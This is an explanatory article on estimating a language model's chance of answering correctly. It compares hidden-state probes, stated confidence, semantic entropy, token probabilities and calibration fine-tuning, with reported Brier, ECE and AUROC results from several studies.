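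Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar test with hints for GSM8K problems, which were not in the training data. They took worked solutions and cut them off at different points. The more of the solution the model saw, the higher its P(IK) generally was. They also tried two kinds of unhelpful hint:

- **Wrong hints** were reasoning the model had written itself that ended in a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with correct hints, although they still partly misled the model.
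- **Irrelevant hints** were solutions to other problems. These lowered P(IK).

The response to wrong hints is the most informative, because a predictor that only detected relevant-looking text would respond the same way to wrong and correct hints. But these tests measured only whether the score moved in a sensible direction. A calibrated score also has to move by the right amount, so a rise from 18% to 78% is correct only if the article raises the model's accuracy by about 60 percentage points.

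### A linear probe on the question

Fine-tuning a whole model to get one number takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues instead left their models unchanged and trained linear probes. They averaged the hidden states at the last input token across all layers (37 vectors for Qwen3-8B) and trained a probe on the result to predict the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. Replacing the probe with a two-layer network made no difference.

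A model has to read the question anyway in order to answer it, so the probe adds only one small calculation, which costs less than generating a single token. Yang and colleagues compared it with two ways of asking the model:

- **Stated confidence:** the model reasons about how likely it is to answer correctly, then writes a probability. The prompt includes a scale running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".
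- **Yes-or-no self-query:** the model says whether it is able to answer correctly. The estimate is the probability it gives to "Yes" relative to "No".

They also recalibrated both with isotonic regression, fitted on the probe's training questions. The Brier scores below use marginal accuracy as the target.

| Model and dataset | Stated | Stated, isotonic | Yes/no | Yes/no, isotonic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
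| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GPQA | 0.267 | 0.121 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.112 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.342 | 0.124 | 0.157 |

The probe had the best score on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five of the seven for Qwen3-8B. Its advantage was much smaller against the recalibrated scores than against the raw ones. On GPQA, isotonic regression alone cut the error of Qwen's yes-or-no answers from 0.342 to 0.124. Adding three solved examples to the stated-confidence prompt didn't consistently help.

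The probes don't need very precise labels. Yang and colleagues retrained them on TriviaQA and GSM8K with 10 samples per question instead of 100. On GSM8K, no Brier score changed by more than 0.0006. On TriviaQA, Olmo's score worsened from 0.110 to 0.112, but Qwen's improved from 0.116 to 0.108 and gpt-oss-20b's from 0.103 to 0.086. Noisier labels shouldn't make a probe better, so these changes probably reflect chance variation in training. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods on TriviaQA are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

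### Why a random guess is a poor baseline

Yang and colleagues say that any useful method should beat a baseline that picks a number between 0 and 1 at random for each question. If m is the mean marginal accuracy on a dataset and v is its variance between questions, the expected Brier score of this baseline is

1/3 − m(1 − m) + v

A predictor that always outputs m scores v. This beats random guessing by 1/3 − m(1 − m), which is at least 1/12. Always answering 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the dataset, beats random guessing by exactly 1/12.

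Predicting the mean is a more useful comparison than random guessing. A probe could beat random guessing by a wide margin just by learning that a dataset is hard, but to beat the mean it has to distinguish between individual questions.

Some of the probes fail this test. Qwen3-8B has a mean accuracy of 3.1% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m can't exceed m(1 − m), so always predicting 3.1% would score at most 0.0300. The probe scored 0.0306, slightly worse than this constant prediction, even though it scored about ten times better than random guessing (0.311).

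We can estimate v for other datasets by rearranging the formula. The estimates are approximate because the published baseline scores seem to come from random draws.

| Model and dataset | Random guess | Always predicting the mean (estimated) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA | 0.275 | 0.19 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.278 | 0.09 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.314 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
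| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 0.211 | 0.13 | 0.157 |

On TriviaQA and MATH-500, the probes clearly distinguish between questions. On GSM8K, the Brier score is low mostly because Qwen gets nearly everything right. On GPQA, the probe seems to have learned nothing useful from its 348 training questions. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured accuracies was −0.008.

Stated confidence can fail in the same way. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write its confidence before it started reasoning. On held-out mathematics problems, its ECE was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely above chance. The model was right 82.8% of the time. Its Brier score against single outcomes was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.142 (0.828 × 0.172) it would have got by always predicting 0.828.

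### How much comes from the wording of the question?

A predictor might do well just by recognizing that some kinds of question are hard. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with a predictor that had no access to the model's hidden states.

Their probe is simpler than a trained regression. They ran six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA at temperature zero and recorded whether each answer was right. They then averaged the hidden states at the last question token, separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The midpoint is then (2, 1).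 Because the averages differ only in the first entry, a question at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

The score is not a probability, so they measured only AUROC. Their label also differs from marginal accuracy, since a model gives essentially one answer at temperature zero. The comparison predictor was a logistic regression trained on the same right-or-wrong labels. Its input was a text embedding of the question, a vector of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model.

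| Model | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.515 |

The text predictor did better for five of the six models, so a good AUROC on familiar questions is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The result doesn't show that the hidden states contain less information than the text, because a difference of averages is a crude probe and the logistic regression had more freedom to fit the data. Tests on new subjects and on pairs of models are better suited to showing whether the hidden states add something that the text lacks.

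The probe needed only about 160 questions for robust performance, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540. The signal was weak in the models' early layers and stopped improving around the middle. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt urged them to answer. These questions had lower scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong, so the direction seems to reflect something like confidence.

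### The exception: gpt-oss-20b

The probe's advantage over stated confidence disappears with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The scores below again come from Yang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Stated, Brier | Stated, isotonic, Brier | Probe, Brier | Stated, rank correlation | Probe, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SimpleQA | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
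| GSM8K | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MATH-500 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| AIME | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPQA | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Without any training, stated confidence had a lower Brier score than the probe on five of the seven datasets. With isotonic regression, its score was lower on six and tied on MATH-500. Some of these gaps were small, and the probe nearly matched stated confidence on TriviaQA when trained on 10 samples per question. The gaps were much larger on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA, where stated confidence also ranked the questions far better.

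The likely explanation is that the model works on the question while it reasons about its chances. It can then state a high probability if it finds a solution and a low one if it gets stuck. The probe has to predict before any of this reasoning takes place. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off, which may be why its stated confidence was so much worse. Yang and colleagues didn't check how often gpt-oss-20b attempts the question in this reasoning, so the explanation is untested. Removing the traces that contain a candidate answer and scoring the rest would be one way to test it.

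Reasoning first isn't enough to produce a good estimate, however. The model also reasoned before answering the yes-or-no query, and that estimate was much worse, with a Brier score of 0.244 on TriviaQA and 0.600 on SimpleQA. A model that has already concluded "Yes" in its reasoning may give that word a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was unsure, whereas a written number between 0 and 1 can express that uncertainty.

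If this explanation is right, gpt-oss-20b is given only the question but generates part of an answer before stating its confidence, so getting its stated confidence takes more compute than using the probe.

### Predicting success before a long trace

An early estimate would save the most time with reasoning models. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, measured the saving for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks. An estimate from the question alone took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while waiting for a full answer and then scoring it took about one to four minutes.

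Unfortunately, these are also the models whose success seems hardest to predict. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on gpt-oss-20b at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Since the weights are the same at all three, any change in the results comes from how long the model reasons. They used two targets:

- **Majority correct:** whether the most common of five answers was right, on three mathematics datasets. The measure is AUROC.
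- **Success rate:** the share of five answers that were right, on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. This is an estimate of marginal accuracy, and the measure is rank correlation.

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy of the majority answer | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, two-layer network | Rank correlation, linear probe | Rank correlation, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
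| Low | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.914 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more, even though the model itself became more accurate. At the high setting, a two-layer network brought the AUROC back up to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that the information is still in the hidden states but no longer in a form a linear probe can use. However, the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates, so this improvement doesn't extend to marginal accuracy.

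Luck could explain much of the recovery to 0.76. The AUROC is an average over three datasets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At the high setting, the majority answer was right on 93.3% of them, which leaves two failures. If the datasets count equally, a third of the reported AUROC depends on how the probe scored those two problems.

Another problem is that the success rates are estimated from only five samples per question, so a question with a marginal accuracy of 0.9 gets a perfect label 59% of the time. As the model improves, more questions share the same label, which leaves fewer differences for any predictor to rank. A simple model based on word frequencies also got worse as reasoning increased, with its rank correlation falling from 0.42 to 0.25, so at least part of the decline comes from the labels rather than the hidden states.

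Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict how hard the AMC problems are for students. These probes, however, kept a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting. The model also wrote longer traces on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A probe can easily detect that a problem looks difficult, but apparent difficulty predicts failure less well as the model learns to solve difficult problems.

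### What can the question reveal if the work happens in the trace?

In principle, a predictor can estimate marginal accuracy before even a long trace begins, because the question, the model and its sampling settings already determine it. In the remainder example, a predictor could correctly output 0.7 without computing the answer, 9, or predicting whether the next run will use Fermat's little theorem. It would only need to recognize the kind of problem and have learned how often the model succeeds on it.

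What the question can't reveal is which run the user will get. A question-only predictor has to give the same score to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question, and this limits its AUROC on single answers even if it is perfect. Suppose half the questions have a marginal accuracy of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, and the predictor outputs exactly these numbers. Then 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong answers come from the easier half. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

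0.75 × 0.875 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) = 0.81

Ni and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.785 from the question alone. This may be close to the best possible figure, which depends on how much accuracy varies between questions.

The practical difficulty is that a model can do only limited computation before it answers. Suppose two problems look alike, but the model's marginal accuracy is 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other, because the second contains a trap that appears only in the fifth step of the solution. A predictor that can't work through five steps in one reading can't tell the problems apart, so its best prediction for both is the average, 0.6.

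Experiments suggest that models often can't find the answer in one reading of the question. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which a model was interrupted after each reasoning step and had to give its final answer immediately. After one step, fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available. Accuracy was 0.14 after two steps, 0.27 after three and 0.56 after the full chain. A probe on the question therefore can't rely on the model having already found the answer.

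*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports a similar limit for Jev, a model that answers in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Jev was right on 99% of items that need fewer than 250 tokens of thinking, but on only 50% of those that need more than 4,000. Qwen3.8-27B, which did reason, stayed above 94%. This is only an analogy, because Jev was choosing answers, not predicting success. Predicting success can be easier, since a probe could learn that long date calculations often go wrong without being able to do one.

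Some outcomes also appear to be settled early. According to *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), linear probes can detect, before a reasoning model's visible reasoning begins, whether it will call an external tool. Changing the hidden states at that point also changed the decision, so the signal helped cause it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they write any reasoning.

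These findings can be reconciled with the interruption test, because whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no choice that may depend mostly on the type of request, whereas the result of a long calculation depends on every step. An early answer can also be wrong, as on question C in the earlier table, where every run answers 6 and the correct answer is 8. A probe might be able to read the 6 from the hidden states before the trace starts. To predict a marginal accuracy of zero, it would also have to detect that 6 is wrong, or have learned from graded examples that the model fails on similar questions.

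## What changes when the predictor reads one finished answer?

Once the model has written an answer, a predictor can also read the reasoning trace. The best estimate is then the probability that this trace is right, not the marginal accuracy. "Single pass" here means the model answers once, as it would anyway, and the predictor reads all or part of that answer.

Two traces for the earlier question about 7^100 divided by 13 could both use Fermat's little theorem. It implies that 7^12 leaves a remainder of 1, so only the remainder of 100 divided by 12 matters.

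- **Sound trace:** the model writes 100 = 8 × 12 + 4, calculates 7^4 = 2,401, and correctly answers 9.
- **Flawed trace:** the model writes the same division but uses the 8 as the exponent instead of the 4. It calculates 7^8 and answers 3.

| What the predictor can detect | Sound trace | Flawed trace |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The method as well | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Some signs of the wrong exponent as well | 0.97 | 0.2 |

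The question-only estimate cannot rank the two traces, and reading them helps only if the predictor picks up something that differs between them.

Predicting more accurately whether a trace is correct can make the predictor's output a worse estimate of the question's marginal accuracy. A predictor that detects the method outputs 0.9 for 60% of traces and 0.4 for the rest, so its mean squared distance from the marginal accuracy of 0.7 is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. A predictor that always identifies whether the trace is correct outputs 1 or 0, and its mean squared distance is 0.21, the same as for a single observed outcome. Averaging such scores over many traces would recover 0.7, but that requires repeated sampling.

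*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Every answer to an easy question gets a confidence of 0.95, and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is 0.95 if there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions. But they can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same confidence. Measuring that ability requires a within-question AUROC, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question.

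### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings:

1. The model answers each question once, always choosing the most probable token, and they store its hidden states.
2. The model answers the question ten more times at a temperature of 1.
3. A language model groups these ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.
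4. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). It is zero when all ten agree and log 10, about 2.3, when all ten differ.
5. A threshold splits the questions into high and low entropy. They choose the threshold that minimizes the squared distances between the entropies and the mean on their side of it.
6. A logistic regression learns to predict "high" or "low" from the stored hidden state, taken either at the last token of the question or at the last token of the answer.

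None of this requires an answer key. BASC, described earlier, also learns from agreement and reads the last hidden state, but it needs only two answers per training question.

Across several models and datasets, probes on the finished answer predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Probes on the question alone did only slightly worse. To check that the probe had learned more than superficial cues, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA questions. The average entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

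They then compared the entropy probes with accuracy probes, which used the same kind of hidden states but were trained to predict whether the stored answer was correct. On familiar data, neither was clearly better at detecting wrong answers. Over six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probes. For Llama-2-7B, the accuracy probes did better on three of the four datasets. Entropy computed from ten fresh samples did better than both kinds of probe. The case for entropy probes is stronger on unfamiliar tasks, which a later section covers.

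The accuracy probes did not outperform the entropy probes, even though they trained on the quantity that the test measured. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Label noise may also have contributed, since each correctness label records one outcome while each entropy label summarizes ten answers, and the probes had only 1,000 to 2,000 training examples.

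When answers were short, accuracy probes also performed about as well on the question alone as on the finished answer. These answers averaged about 15 characters and contained no reasoning, so they added little information to the question.

### Why entropy is not a probability of being correct

Questions A, B and C from the first section show what can go wrong if we treat low entropy as a high chance of success. For the labels below, we assume that these three questions are the whole training set.

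| Question | Shares of the ten answers | Semantic entropy | Label | Marginal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | high | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | high | 0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | low | 0.0 |

Like the agreement rate, entropy doesn't depend on which group of answers is correct. A probe that perfectly predicted these labels would flag A and B as uncertain but not C, which the model always gets wrong.

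The probe outputs the probability that the entropy is above the threshold, so an output of 0.9 doesn't mean that the answer has a 10% chance of being right. Converting this output into a probability that the answer is right requires graded answers, for example to fit an isotonic curve.

Entropy is also a property of the question, so an entropy probe has the same training target for the flawed trace above as for the sound one. Whether a predictor learns to judge individual answers therefore depends on its labels as well as on what it reads.

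### Probes on reasoning traces

Long reasoning traces give a probe much more information than one finished answer does, because reasoning models often reach an answer, express doubt and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" so that every chunk contained one intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade these answers. They then trained a small network to predict whether each answer was correct from the hidden state at the chunk's last token. In many cases, the best network was a linear probe.

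They tested six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three mathematics datasets and one logic dataset. ECE was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations. As with question-only probes, achieving a lower Brier score than always predicting the average is a more demanding test. The comparison below is approximate because it assumes that the test data have the same share of correct chunks as the published figure.

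| Model and dataset | Share of chunks correct | Always predicting that share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 76.9% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, KnowLogic | 44.3% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 84.3% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MATH | 84.4% | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The probes beat the constant prediction clearly in mathematics and only narrowly on the logic puzzles of KnowLogic.

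Such a probe can also save computation. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama-8B model at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above 0.85. This cut generated tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% without changing accuracy. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when using the probe.

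### Reading a trace before it ends

A probe can also read a partial trace. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partial trace as the probability that a continuation sampled from that point ends in a correct answer. This value equals the marginal accuracy before the first step and becomes 1 or 0 once the answer is written.

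In the remainder example, the value starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.9 when the model chooses Fermat's little theorem. If the model then uses the wrong exponent, the value might fall to 0.1 rather than 0, because the model could still correct the mistake. The average value over all traces remains 0.7 at every step. A probe can learn these values without extra sampling if every step is labeled with its trace's final outcome. By the conditional-mean argument, the probe's best output at each step is the average outcome of traces with similar hidden states at that step.

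Zhang and colleagues found that their probe predicted correctness more accurately as the model approached an answer. With the Llama-8B model on MATH, the probe classified 79% of intermediate answers correctly at the end of the chunk. Its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower halfway through and 14 points lower a tenth of the way in. Since 77% of these answers were correct, always guessing "correct" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best, so the rise is more informative than the figures themselves.

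In forecasting, reading the trace adds less. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. They trained probes at several points in the trace and used a late one for their main comparison. Over 3,020 runs on 302 questions, that probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758. The model was overconfident at the top of its range, where it stated about 0.93 but was right 70% of the time. Fitting an isotonic curve to the stated confidence might therefore have removed much of the difference in ECE.

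Probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so they separated right and wrong forecasts about as well before the reasoning as after it. A larger model from the same family seems to settle many of its forecasts early. When Sarfati and colleagues made it answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A probe can therefore predict correctness midway through a trace while relying mostly on information that was already available from the question.

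A partial trace may also contain the answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. In 56% of its answers to logic questions, the text before the final-answer line already stated the correct conclusion. A probe on that text may therefore be checking a stated answer rather than predicting success. To address this, Kirin tested the probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only runs that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On 1,164 further questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe.

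### Confidence without any training

Every sampled token comes with a probability, so the estimate that takes the least computation is an average of these probabilities. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares several such averages on mathematical questions. The average can cover the whole response or only the tokens of the final answer, and it can be an ordinary or a geometric mean. The geometric mean gives more weight to unlikely tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 1, 1, 0.4 and 1, the ordinary mean is 0.85 and the geometric mean is 0.80.

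They also tested p(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. After answering, the model judges whether its answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of "True" relative to "False". Appending this short extra query to the original run instead of starting a new prompt gave similar calibration and reduced the extra token processing by 88%.

The table gives ECE for three of the five models. GSMHard is a harder version of GSM8K.

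| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Whole response, mean | Whole response, geometric mean | Answer tokens, mean | p(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 |
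| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 |

Averages over the whole response had a lower ECE than averages over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The answer tokens are nearly useless as a raw confidence. For Qwen3-8B, their ECE equals the model's error rate, as it would if the confidence were always 1. This makes sense because the answer's probability is conditional on the reasoning before it. Once the flawed trace has calculated that 7^8 leaves a remainder of 3, the model is almost certain to write "3".

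Whole-response averages barely respond to how hard the dataset is, so their good scores on GSM8K are less impressive than they look. If confidence is too high throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For Llama-3.2-3B, that sum is 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on GSMHard and 0.89 on SVAMP, although accuracy ranges from 0.26 to 0.82. The estimate therefore looks calibrated when accuracy happens to be near 0.9. The averages still carry some information for ranking, because Ma and colleagues found small differences between right and wrong responses that build up over the trace.

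Isotonic regression repairs the calibration if graded answers are available. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, it reduced the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064. A curve fitted to a nearly constant score can get a low ECE just by returning the average accuracy.

A trained probe can outperform token probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on MATH problems, using Qwen3-8B's hidden state just before its final answer, and tested it on 580 runs from the AIME and AMC competitions. The probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities.

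### Choosing between answers to the same question

All the AUROCs so far pool answers to different questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead measured how well confidence scores rank answers to the same question, using nine models, four datasets and 30 answers per question. They also used each confidence score to weight a majority vote over ten answers, and counted how many answers an unweighted vote needed to match the weighted one.

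| Confidence method | ECE after recalibration | Right answer scored above wrong one | Answers needed by an unweighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| p(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated method was the worst at choosing between answers, as the example of easy and hard questions suggests.

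Probes can have the same weakness. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using factual questions. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the probe's ECE was 0.015, versus 0.178 for stated confidence. But its within-question AUROC was only 0.650, and a second model's was 0.637. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to teach a model better stated confidence rather than to select answers, and the next section covers that training.

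Kirin's probe on the first 48 tokens did better. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from only 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points even if the pairs are independent. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal was visible in the words. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

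Some methods directly target differences between traces. *CLUE* (2025) subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, which should remove much of what the question alone contributes. *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier that reads hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and picks the candidate solution with the highest score.

In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) score traces while the model is still writing them. They start 64 traces per question and, whenever the GPU runs out of memory, drop the one with the lowest average score. They then take a vote over the surviving traces' answers, weighted by score. This method was more accurate than an unweighted vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.3 to 6.3 percentage points. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of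 a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 57.9% to 64.2% and cut the time per problem from 2,055 to 856 seconds.

These results are compatible with those of Xi and colleagues. A score that ranks answers only slightly better than chance may be no better than a vote when used alone, but it can still improve the vote when used to weight the answers. Both kinds of vote require the model to start many traces, so neither is a single-pass method.

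### Is a wrong answer worth another attempt?

A predictor can correctly give a finished answer a response-level confidence of 0.1 whether the question's marginal accuracy is 0.7 or zero. Another attempt will probably succeed if the marginal accuracy is 0.7, but no number of attempts will help if it is zero.

Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell such cases apart, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They sampled continuations from many points in each wrong trace and sorted the traces into three types:

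- **Capability gap:** hardly any continuation succeeded, even from the start.
- **Near miss:** a correct answer remained within reach throughout.
- **Point of no return:** success was possible at first but became very unlikely partway through.

Their main probe was trained on whether the final answer was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it separated right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 without hidden states.

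At the last step, the probe gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 47% of near misses and 81% of traces with a point of no return. The rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%. The probe therefore missed most wrong answers to problems that the model can hardly ever solve, and was best at catching failures that another attempt might fix. It was still well calibrated overall because wrong traces were a minority.

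This pattern isn't built into the hidden states, because a second probe on the same states reversed it. That probe, trained partly on the measured success rates of continuations, scored near misses higher than traces with a point of no return. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the experiment doesn't show that the labels alone caused the reversal.

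## Can a model be fine-tuned to state the estimate in words?

Probes need the model's hidden states, and companies that offer a model only through a text interface usually don't provide them. The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its own weights change, until the confidence it states is accurate. Most methods follow the same recipe:

1. The model answers each training question several times.
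2. The researchers compute a rate from these answers, such as the share that are correct or the agreement rate.
3. They attach the rate to an answer. It can be text after the answer, such as "Confidence: 70%", or a target for the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct.
4. They fine-tune the model on the result.

"Single pass" here means one ordinary answer followed by a short statement of confidence. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a yes-or-no query adds about ten generated tokens.

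### Why written numbers need better labels

One right-or-wrong outcome per question can be enough to train a probe, because training averages the labels of similar questions. The same is true of a yes-or-no query, where the estimate is a probability, but one outcome per question isn't enough to train a model to write its estimate as a number in text.

Researchers usually fine-tune language models with log loss on each token, which treats "95" and "5" as two unrelated words. The model therefore learns how often each label occurs, not the average of the labels. Suppose a group of questions looks identical to the model, and 60% are labeled "95%" and 40% are labeled "5%". The average label is 59%, but the model learns to write "95" with probability 0.6 and "5" with probability 0.4. If it always picks the most probable token, it writes "95" for every question in the group.

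There is some direct evidence that the choice of training label matters. A model trained only on labels of 0 and 1 will rarely write a number in between. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write its confidence after answering mathematics problems. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.325 when each label was a single outcome, written as 0 or 1, and 0.199 when each label was the share of ten samples that were correct.

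Averaging several samples before training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because questions that look alike to the model can still have very different rates.

### Self-Calibration

In Self-Calibration, Huang and colleagues ask the model "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" after each answer and use the probability of "Yes" as the confidence, instead of a written number. This is the p(True) query from the previous section, but they train the model to answer it.

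The label needs no answer key. It is an agreement rate in which each sample counts in proportion to the confidence c that the untrained model gave it:

label for answer y = (sum of c over samples that answer y) / (sum of c over all samples)

In the remainder example, suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for each of the seven 9s, 0.6 for each of the two 3s and 0.5 for the single 1. The total is 6.3 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 8. The label for 9 is 6.3/8 = 0.79, compared with a plain agreement rate of 0.7, and the label for 3 is 0.15. Dividing by the total cancels any error that scales every confidence by the same factor. It can't help on question C, where all ten runs give the same wrong answer, so the label is 1 whatever the confidences are.

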